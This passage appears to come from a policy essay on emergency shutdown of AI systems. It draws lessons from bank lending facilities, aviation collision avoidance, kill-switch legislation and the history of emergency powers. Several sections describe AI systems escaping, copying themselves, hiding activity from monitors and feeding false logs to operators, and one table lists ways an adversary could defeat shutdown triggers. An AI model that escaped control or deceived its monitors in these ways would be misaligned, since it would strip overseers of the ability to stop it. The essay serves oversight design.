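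Many other banks had also neglected this preparation. *Many small US banks not ready to borrow from Fed* (Reuters, 2023) cites an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond who judged that a meaningful share had lacked ready access to the Fed's discount window, at least until recently. One large bank that Reuters contacted had last tested its access before 2010. In July 2023 regulators urged banks to include the window in their emergency plans and to practise with small loans. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by obtaining the power to disconnect a data centre without checking that the centre's staff knew how to carry out the order.

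### Stigma and the encouragement of risk

*Stigma* may keep banks from using a facility even when they are ready to. If investors believe that only weak banks borrow in an emergency, healthy banks stay away, which makes the belief more accurate. The Federal Reserve publishes loan details only after two years, but rumours about who borrowed spread sooner. In December 2007 it began auctioning loans to many banks at once so that borrowing would be less revealing. In March 2020, eight of the largest American banks announced together that they were using the discount window.

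Brookings' *What did the Fed do after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* records that borrowing at the Fed's discount window jumped from $4.6 billion on 9 March 2023 to $152.9 billion on 15 March, well above the previous record of $111 billion, set in 2008. First Republic probably accounted for a large part of the total, so the jump may not mean that the stigma of borrowing there had vanished.

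Other critics worry that the facilities create *moral hazard*. A bank that expects a rescue can take bigger risks, keeping the profits if they pay off and leaving others with part of the losses if they don't. Lenders usually guard against this by demanding good collateral and charging a relatively high interest rate.

The Federal Reserve relaxed the first of these after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Its new emergency programme lent against the face value of bonds instead of their market value, so a bank could borrow $100 against a bond that would sell for only $80. The government also protected all depositors at the failed bank, including the uninsured, although shareholders lost their investment. The Federal Reserve credits the programme with helping to avert a wider banking crisis, and banks had repaid every loan by March 2025. Repayment doesn't answer the objection, though, because the harm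 would come later, if banks took more interest-rate risk or depositors checked less carefully where they put their money.

Research on the Home Loan Banks is mixed. GAO cites studies from 2000 and 2005 in which economists at the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer warned that these lenders' first claim on a failed bank's assets could subsidise risk-taking. A 2023 review by the Home Loan Banks' regulator found that their policies reduce this problem. An Urban Institute study from the same year linked greater use of their loans to fewer bank failures, especially among small banks.

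AI companies could respond similarly. If a regulator promises to shut down any model that escapes, a company may spend less on preventing escapes. A government could reduce that temptation by making companies pay for the response and by requiring them to have working monitoring of their own first.

### Using the time that a pause provides

A circuit breaker pauses trading for 15 minutes to give investors time to read the news and reconsider their orders. On 4 January 2016, Chinese investors used the pause to prepare to sell, and prices fell faster when trading resumed.

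An AI company could apply the same design to a safety test. If two monitoring systems reported suspicious activity, software would stop the test for twelve hours, and an investigation team chosen in advance would start work at once. A false alarm would delay testing by half a day, so the company could set the threshold much lower than for a permanent shutdown.

Unlike a trading halt, a pause in an internal AI test should not end automatically. Exchanges reopen automatically because a closed market harms people who need to trade. Few people outside the company depend on an internal test, so it could stay off until someone has found the cause and approved a restart. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its tests for two days, but the models soon regained internet access.

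## Automatic triggers and triggers that a person must confirm

Anyone who prepares a response in advance has to decide how much a person should do between the trigger and the action. When the S&P 500 falls 7%, software stops trading automatically, whereas an American nuclear launch normally needs the president's order. Waiting for a person's approval takes time, but that person may notice that the alarm is false.

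### Four designs

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces a ten-level scale for dividing work between people and computers, which the engineer Thomas Sheridan helped to develop. At the lowest level people do everything, and at the highest a computer acts and ignores them. The designs below draw on that scale. Suppose monitoring detects a model copying itself to outside servers:

1. *Fully automatic*: software cuts the connection at once and informs staff afterwards.
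2. *Automatic unless vetoed*: software warns the engineer on duty and cuts the connection after five minutes unless the engineer stops it.
3. *Action only on confirmation*: nothing happens until the engineer approves.
4. *Confirmation with a default*: software asks the engineer to approve shutting the model down everywhere. If nobody answers within five minutes, it takes a milder step that the company chose in advance, such as cutting the connection.

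The default needs to be milder than the full response. Otherwise this design works almost exactly like a veto, since silence leads to the full response in both cases.

| Design | The alarm is false | Nobody can reach the engineer | An adversary interferes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | The response goes ahead anyway | No difference | The adversary hides the sign, or sets off the alarm on purpose |
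| Automatic unless vetoed | The response goes ahead unless the engineer spots the mistake in time | The response goes ahead, even if the alarm is false | The adversary blocks the warning or fakes a veto |
| Action only on confirmation | Nothing happens if the engineer spots the mistake | Nothing happens, even if the danger is real | The adversary cuts the phone line or talks the engineer out of acting |
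| Confirmation with a default | The engineer can refuse | The milder step goes ahead | The adversary blocks the request, so that only the milder step follows |

Adversaries are hard to plan for because some benefit from disconnection and others from preventing it. An escaping model benefits from inaction, so a lack of response should lead to disconnection. A criminal who wants to knock out an AI service used by hospitals benefits from disconnection and may try to cause a false alarm. Requiring two independent monitoring systems to agree makes a false alarm harder to cause, but it also makes a real alarm easier to suppress, because the adversary needs to disable only one of them.

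### When confirmation is worth the delay

Confirmation is worth its delay when the false activations it prevents would cost more than the harm done while waiting. For a single alarm, this means:

**chance the alarm is false × share of false alarms the person catches × cost of a false activation > chance the alarm is real × harm done while waiting**

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) use the same kind of expected-value calculation to decide whether a person or a machine should detect faults. They compare how often each misses a real fault or reports a false one, and how serious those mistakes are.

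Suppose nine in ten alarms are false, an engineer takes an hour to check each alarm and catches 80% of the false ones, and a real danger does $500,000 of harm in that hour. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much the choice between an automatic trigger and human confirmation depends on whether the action is reversible.

| | Pausing one internal test | Permanently wiping a data centre's disks |
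|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false activation | $20,000 | $200 million |
| Expected saving from confirmation | 0.9 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $14,400 | 0.9 × 0.8 × $200 million = $144 million |
| Expected harm from waiting | 0.1 × $500,000 = $50,000 | 0.1 × $500,000 = $50,000 |
| Better choice | Automatic | Confirmation |

A company would need to expect more than $1.44 billion of harm in that hour before letting software wipe the disks without a person's confirmation. The result for the pause is less certain because an automatic trigger needs a reasonably accurate alarm. If only 2% of alarms were real, requiring confirmation would be better even for a pause.

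The company can also combine the two actions. Software pauses the test immediately, and the engineer then decides whether to wipe the disks. If the pause has stopped the harm, taking an hour to decide has little downside.

The formula leaves out the chance that the engineer rejects a real alarm. OpenAI's on-call staff did something like this in June 2026, when they advised that the test did not need to stop. If the engineer rejects one real alarm in ten, and each such mistake costs $5 million, the expected cost of confirmation rises by $50,000. That strengthens the case for an automatic pause but barely affects the case for requiring confirmation before a wipe.

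At the other extreme, an engineer who approves every request catches no false alarms, and confirmation only adds delay.

### Evidence that people approve wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had invented the product and its errors, so the figures don't carry over directly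 to hospitals.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affects experts' use of AI advice. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with AI estimates. They had to hurry on half of the images. The AI made them more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon an answer they had previously got right. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied more on the AI when they had to hurry.

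Other studies differ on how much people rely on automated advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them. A 2025 study of 223 dermatologists found that they relied little on AI advice.

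None of these experiments involved an emergency shutdown, where the person approving also has to worry about the consequences of the action. Still, a planner shouldn't assume that an engineer will catch 80% of false alarms. If the engineer catches only 20%, requiring confirmation before a wipe is still worth the delay, with an expected saving of $36 million, but four in five false alarms would destroy the data. A wipe therefore needs a stronger check, such as a second person who looks at the original logs without seeing the first person's answer.

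Giving people only the unusual cases doesn't solve the problem either. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operators, whom engineers had typically left in charge of abnormal conditions.

### The Überlingen collision

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two planes. Both planes carried a *collision avoidance system*, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. About 35 seconds before a possible collision, the system issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The systems on the two planes coordinate so that their instructions don't conflict. Pilots had to carry out the instruction themselves.

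One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled a visual collision warning on the ground and the main telephone system, and the backup phones didn't work either. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the American aviation regulator, gives the sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both systems warn of nearby traffic |
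| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's system instructs its crew to climb, and the Boeing's instructs its crew to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller is busy at the other screen |
| 21:35:32 | The planes collide |

A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, could see the danger and tried three times to phone Zurich. In the Tupolev, the copilot said the system was telling them to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the automatic instruction, so both planes descended. If both crews had followed their systems, the planes would not have collided.

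Each crew was following its own training. The system's manufacturer had described it as a backup to air traffic control, and the Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on clearer American guidance. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, had correctly advised in its 1997 training guidance that pilots should follow the system if it conflicts with the controller (quoted in ICAO, 2002).

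A near-collision in January 2001 had also been a warning. A Japanese controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed, although its collision avoidance system was instructing them to climb. The other plane was also descending, as its own system had instructed. The pilots avoided a collision by sight, but the sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Japan published its investigation on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

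### The new rule and how pilots followed it

ICAO wrote to governments on 30 August 2002 to stress the importance of following the advisory. Its council adopted a new standard for airlines' operations manuals on 13 March 2003, and the standard applied from 27 November, according to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003). Under the revised procedures in ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment* (2003), pilots must follow the advisory immediately, even against a controller's order, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may depart from it if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about stalling or hitting the ground take priority.

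The system ranks above the controller partly because a controller may not know that a pilot has received an advisory, and so may give the opposite order. The two automatic systems, however, have already coordinated with each other.

Many pilots still don't comply. FlightGlobal reports a study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, of 1,184 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. After eight seconds, pilots were following 38% of them correctly and manoeuvring in the opposite direction in 33%. Most of the advisories told pilots to level off, often when the plane was about to do so anyway, but the rate of correct responses to orders to climb or descend never exceeded 30%. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites a higher overall figure of 58.7% from a Eurocontrol study published in April 2021.

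These pilots made the opposite mistake from the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions. A person who must confirm a trigger can therefore approve a wrong one or reject a correct one, and clear rules don't guarantee that people will follow them within seconds.

Airbus has responded by letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre unless the crew takes over, so the crew no longer has to confirm it first. In an analysis of more than 130,000 flights by two of its aircraft types, Airbus found that crews left the autopilot on for 91% of advisories.

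An AI incident could produce a similar conflict. A cloud provider's software might disconnect a model that is spreading, while an engineer at the model's developer, unaware of the disconnection, moves the model to another data centre to restore service. The two companies would have to agree beforehand that the automatic stop takes priority, and the engineer would need to see immediately that it had happened.

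### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) proposes choosing between automatic and human triggers according to the kind of incident. Its framework covers only catastrophic cases, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. No response plan will help if regaining control is impossible, so the priority is to prevent those cases.

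The remaining incidents are either *adversarial*, meaning an AI system intentionally undermines human control, or *accidental*, meaning they have structural causes, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental incidents, because separating the systems ends the harmful process and operators can then restore them quickly. An adversarial system adapts and may return when the restrictions end, so officials should authorise increasingly severe measures against it and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

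| Severity | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: authorised escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: at most one facility | Kill switches, isolation of the system, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation, use of other AI against the system |
| Class 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power |
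| Class 2: widespread infrastructure shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

The severity of the response should roughly match the damage, so officials would move to a higher class of measures once the incident threatened about as much harm as those measures would cause. Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers poorly suited to most Class 2 measures because a false alarm would be so harmful. This agrees with the calculation for wiping a data centre.

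Gruetzemacher makes a suggestion that conflicts with this caution, which is that a protocol may need to make Class 2 shutdown the default if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. A broken phone network could then help cause a catastrophe. Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders for what to do if the president disappeared during an attack had a similar flaw.

### When nobody knows which kind it is

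Investigators may need days to learn whether an incident is accidental or adversarial. After the Hugging Face break-in, they needed days just to learn whose models were responsible. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't address how to distinguish accidental incidents from adversarial ones during detection.

Suppose AI agents at a cloud provider suddenly start renting thousands of machines. They might be caught in a feedback loop, each reserving capacity because the others are, or one model might be gathering computing power to escape. If officials mistake a feedback loop for an escape attempt, the loop may exhaust the provider's capacity while they wait for authorisation. Software may stop a real escape attempt in time even if officials mistake it for a loop, but a quick restart could then let the model continue from copies hidden elsewhere.

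The provider can avoid guessing whether the cause is an accident or an adversary by stopping the agents automatically, as it would for an accident, and requiring investigators to approve the restart, as it would for an adversary. This makes the outage longer when the cause turns out to be harmless. The approach works best for small, reversible measures. Cutting off a national network could itself kill people, so officials would still have to judge the evidence before doing that.

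The framework's scenarios also suggest that intent is a poor guide to how fast harm grows. In one adversarial case, a highly capable system has just escaped but hasn't yet spread, so officials have only a short time to stop it easily. In one accidental case, people lose control over many years as they come to depend on AI, and there may be no sudden event to trigger a circuit breaker. Whether to automate the first response depends more on how fast the harm grows and whether people can undo the response than on intent.

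### Deterrence, reassurance and judgement

Supporters of automatic triggers argue that a guaranteed response deters adversaries, who can't count on officials to hesitate. An automatic stop can also reassure outsiders, because a company under commercial pressure can't talk itself out of it. But this only works if outsiders can check that the mechanism works and that the company hasn't quietly raised the threshold.

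Deterrence could work in an AI incident only if the system is adversarial and weighs its chances of success. Gruetzemacher wants deliberate authorisation for incidents of this kind. In that framework, deterrence comes mainly from preparing supplies of food, medicine and power, so that leaders would be willing to order a damaging shutdown. Nobody has shown that such preparations would influence an AI system. Automating the trigger might make the threat even more credible, but it would also make a mistaken shutdown more likely.

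Critics reply that automatic triggers remove judgement when it matters most, in cases the designers didn't foresee. Designers can build in some judgement beforehand. Inagaki gives the example of an engine fire during take-off, when the fire bell may not ring until the plane reaches about 400 feet. But engineers could write that exception only because they had foreseen fires during take-off.

Judgement also needs time and information, and the Tupolev's crew had only 36 seconds and two contradictory instructions. An automatic pause can give an official a day to investigate, which puts them in a much better position to notice that an alarm makes no sense.

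People also need permission to act before the automatic threshold is reached. A model or company can stay just below a known threshold, and an engineer who notices this should be able to stop the test anyway.

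## Standing legal authority to stop an AI system in an emergency

An engineer can stop a company's own test with the company's permission, but a government official needs a law that allows them to order the company's AI system stopped. Standing authority, granted before an emergency, saves time because the official can act first and leave much of the deliberation until afterward.

Normally an agency gathers evidence and hears the company's objections before issuing an order. With standing authority, legislators settle the general questions in advance, such as which systems an official may stop and for what reasons. In an emergency, the official only has to decide whether those rules apply, and the company can object afterwards, first to the agency and then in court.

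A mistaken order stays in force until somebody overturns it, so customers might lose a service for days because an official misread the evidence. Legislators therefore have to decide how quickly a review must follow an order, and how much an official may do before that review.

### The export order of June 2026

The US government has already stopped AI models without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so the models went offline everywhere.

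Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) presents the order as a sign that companies and users need a more stable regulatory system.

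Officials acted quickly here without a dedicated law, which weakens the claim that they need one for speed. But the order stopped the models completely only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. A company that could tell them apart might have kept its models running for Americans. Export law would also be poorly suited to stopping a model that copies itself between two American data centres.

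### The AI Kill Switch Act clause by clause

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require large AI companies to keep a working way to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

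The bill would apply only if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test might exempt even a large company's newest model, because a model released in March would have earned nothing the year before. The department could close this gap when it updates both definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

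Within the same 90 days, the department would have to write rules requiring companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version.

The department could issue an order only after a *covered incident*, which must happen outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

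1. sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
2. unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
3. concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

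The Secretary of Homeland Security makes the decision, acting through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. CISA checks compliance independently, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

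Review begins only once the order is in force:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 48 hours after the order | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request does not suspend the order |
| 5 days after that request | The Secretary must answer, and silence counts as a refusal |
| 60 days after the order | The company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order |

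A company that uses its full 48 hours could therefore wait seven days for an answer from the same official who issued the order. If this exchange had to happen first, it would take longer than the six days left for deciding and authorising in the earlier one-week example. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no end date for the order.

The bill sets penalties of up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. A company that earns $500 million a year from a system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so defying an emergency order would cost it far more than obeying. One that earns $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the penalty. The Secretary can impose a penalty only after notice and a hearing, which is too slow to make a company comply in the first hours. The Secretary can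 also ask the Attorney General to sue, for example to get a court order.

### A power that begins with an incident

Under this bill, the Secretary can issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". A test result showing that a model could help build a weapon would not be enough. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only in relation to the measures companies should be able to take. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a broader power to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

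Still, only one of the four kinds of incident, the one about deaths and economic damage, requires any harm. If a model hides its copying from a monitoring system, the Secretary could act before the copies do anything else. The definition of loss of control is so wide that almost any unintended goal might count, including one that an AI agent pursues because it misunderstood an instruction. These broad definitions make early action possible, but they leave the proportionality requirement as the main limit on the Secretary.

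The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in or to the awkward use of export law in June, although the announcement presents it as an answer to both. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. In June, according to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department was worried about the models' hacking abilities, and an ability alone is not a covered incident.

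The Secretary also has to find out about the incident. Companies would have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident to report it, which is the same general limit as in California's SB 53 and too long for a one-week window.

An opinion article in CyberScoop urges Congress to reject the bill, arguing that mandatory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. For instance, an attacker who seized the shutdown mechanism could switch off an AI system that a power company relies on for its defence. The bill requires the department to consider disruption to infrastructure only when it writes the rules for companies, and does not make this a separate condition for each order.

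At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California, Congress and Europe

On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include a broader power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They also call for independent testing during training, development and deployment, and would let the state cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

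Officials could impose the cap before anything had gone wrong, even on a company that had not yet released its model. The cap therefore addresses the takeoff itself, rather than one system as a shutdown order does. But officials would find a particular limit harder to justify to a court than a shutdown order, because they would be restricting research for what it might lead to.

California's legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

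Congress could also limit what California may do. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different bill, the SAFE AI Act, but she had not published its text by the end of the month. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would override weaker state rules and leave more protective ones in place. A stricter California law would have a good chance of surviving under that outline, but the FRONTIER Act could block much of the testing and reporting that California officials would use to decide when to exercise a shutdown power.

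British MPs proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres. According to Okoone's *MPs propose establishing a legal "kill switch" for rogue AI systems*, operators would receive advance notice and reasons, and could challenge an order in the High Court. Advance notice protects a company better than the American petition, which comes after the order. But it also uses up part of the window, and could be dangerous if the AI system can read the notice.

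The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes a warning that the superintelligences would come from the United States. The reasoning appears to be that a British switch can't stop a system built and run abroad. That is a fair objection to relying on national powers alone, but it is weaker for copies running in a British data centre, where a British order might be the only one anyone has to obey.

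The European Union already has a related power. According to the consultant Alex Goryachev, the European Commission's AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to request measures against general-purpose models, including restricting a model or withdrawing it from the EU market. Withdrawal stops a company from selling a model in Europe, but it does not by itself stop copies running without the company's permission.

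### Finding the party that can carry out the order

Even an official with clear legal power may send an order to stop an AI system to the wrong company. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, uses the term *intervention owner* for whoever has technical control over a particular way of stopping a system. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026) explain that the intervention owner may not be the developer. An official has to work out where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them.

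If a criminal misuses a commercial model, the developer can block the criminal's account. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several companies to act together. Goryachev makes the same point about companies that build agents on somebody else's model, since they can shut down only their own part of the system.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a 2026 Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, arranges the possible responses in six levels, each generally costlier and less precise than the one before.

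| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary disconnection and cancelling of credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
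| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compulsory network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges and data centre landlords | Officials must reach many private companies, using legal powers that are untested or unsuited to the task |
| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses machines abroad |

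Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system's power had to be cut tomorrow, neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could lawfully do it quickly. Private companies might act voluntarily. If they refused, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, and they would first have to find out where the system was running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the system could be running in many smaller and less visible places.

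To illustrate the problem, the paper describes a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data centre space. Over several weeks the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and begins extracting payments. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The model's developer has no control over the agent or the machines it runs on.

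The AI Kill Switch Act would help little in this case. The mid-sized firm probably earns less than $500 million from the system, so the Secretary could not send it an order. The developer probably earns enough to receive one but cannot stop the agent. The landlord and the electricity company could stop it, but the bill gives the Secretary no power over them. The Secretary would also be unable to order another firm to disconnect its machines if a model copied itself to that firm's data centre, unless the firm also sold the model on the required scale.

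Colgan and colleagues similarly think that current proposals in general concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Legislators could extend the order power to cover cloud providers and data centre operators, require each to keep a contact on duty, and appoint judges to hear urgent requests at night. These steps would make it faster to authorise and carry out a shutdown without committing anyone to one.

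The legal gap matters most for moderately dangerous systems. The paper acknowledges that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a national catastrophe. But a utility would probably not cut off a customer illegally to stop an AI system that threatened a few hundred companies, and by the time the threat was obvious enough to change that, the system might have spread.

### How much discretion officials should have

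Lawyers disagreed about how to design emergency powers long before anyone proposed using them on AI. Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) argues that a president should be able to act alone for only a week or two after a major terrorist attack. A majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Later extensions would need 60%, then 70% and eventually 80% of the votes. A smaller and smaller minority could therefore end the emergency, so the government would have to keep persuading its opponents that the danger is real. South Africa's constitution has a simpler rule: the first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60%.

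Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defended wide executive discretion in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argued that in an emergency the executive has the best information and can act fastest, so judges and legislators who second-guess it will often make matters worse. They also doubted that emergency powers steadily accumulate, since American governments have given up many such powers when wars ended. In a later book, *The Executive Unbound*, they argued that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than legal rules do.

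The June export order gives some support to Posner and Vermeule's view of how governments behave, because officials stretched an existing law to fit a new problem. It is less reassuring about public opinion as a restraint, since voters can't easily judge an order when the evidence concerns secret hacking abilities. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness because it would exempt from freedom of information laws any nonpublic information that companies submit. Congress would receive a report on each order, but outsiders might never learn whether it was justified.

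Ackerman's scheme of rising majorities would need changing to work for a single AI system. Just over a fifth of legislators could eventually make a shutdown order lapse by withholding their votes, allowing a dangerous model to be switched back on. A court could instead require the government to prove at fixed intervals that the system is still dangerous. Rising majorities are better suited to broad measures, such as an industry-wide cap on self-improvement, where a temporary rule is more likely to become permanent.

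Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who gives the order, since it names one official. It is much vaguer about when an order is justified, because it defines loss of control broadly. The bill also leaves the scope of an order largely to the Secretary, who might stop one version of a model or every product built on it.

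In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), a separate essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Frazier fears that worry about AI catastrophe will make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency exists. Supporters of standing authority can reply that passing a law in calm conditions is the best chance to put limits in it, but this works only if the limits actually constrain officials. A Secretary who can describe ordinary misbehaviour by an AI agent as a loss of control could threaten a company for political reasons, and the company might give in rather than spend months in court.

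### Whether emergency powers end

American experience suggests that emergency powers often outlast the crisis that prompted them. In 1973 a Senate committee found four national emergencies still in force, the oldest dating from the bank closures of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents went on renewing the emergency declared over the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979 for more than 40 years.

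Many of the long emergencies support economic sanctions that Congress broadly accepts, so their persistence is not always abuse. But an expiry date achieves little when the official who holds the power can renew it alone. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the vote, as Donald Trump did in 2019 over the emergency declaration used to fund a border wall. Congress was able to end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, about three years after it began, because President Biden signed the resolution.

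Courts have been an uneven check on emergency powers. Reader Supported News' *State of Permanent Fake Emergency*, an opinion article strongly critical of Trump, argues that judges have, with a couple of exceptions, taken the president's word that an emergency exists. An appeals court might also be reluctant to question the Secretary of Homeland Security's account of an AI system's behaviour, which few judges could assess for themselves.

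Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. The emergencies may not have caused the decline, since a severe crisis can lead to both, and a leader who already wants to weaken democracy has a reason to declare an emergency. The emergency powers in the study were also far broader than an order to stop one company's product.

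A closer comparison is the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) narrow power to ground a type of aircraft by emergency order. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order 20 months later, once it accepted that Boeing's software changes had fixed the fault and had approved new pilot training. The FAA already had this power before the first crash in October 2018, but used it only after a second crash had killed another 157 people.

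## What rehearsal does for decisions made under time pressure

An official who has the legal power to stop an AI system still has to recognise when to use that power. People with only minutes to decide can rarely list and compare their options, so they fall back on what they already know how to do, which rehearsal can improve.

### How fire commanders decide

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how experts choose between options when they have almost no time. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports their interviews with 26 American fire officers, who had 23 years of experience on average, about 32 difficult incidents. The researchers reconstructed each incident and identified 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. Commanders made 78% of these decisions in under a minute. They showed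 signs of comparing two or more options at fewer than 12% of the points. At more than 80%, they recognised the situation as typical and did what usually works.

Klein and colleagues called this *recognition-primed decision-making*:

1. The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke.
2. The cues match a familiar type of fire.
3. The match brings to mind the usual response, and an expectation of what should happen next.
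4. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the response.
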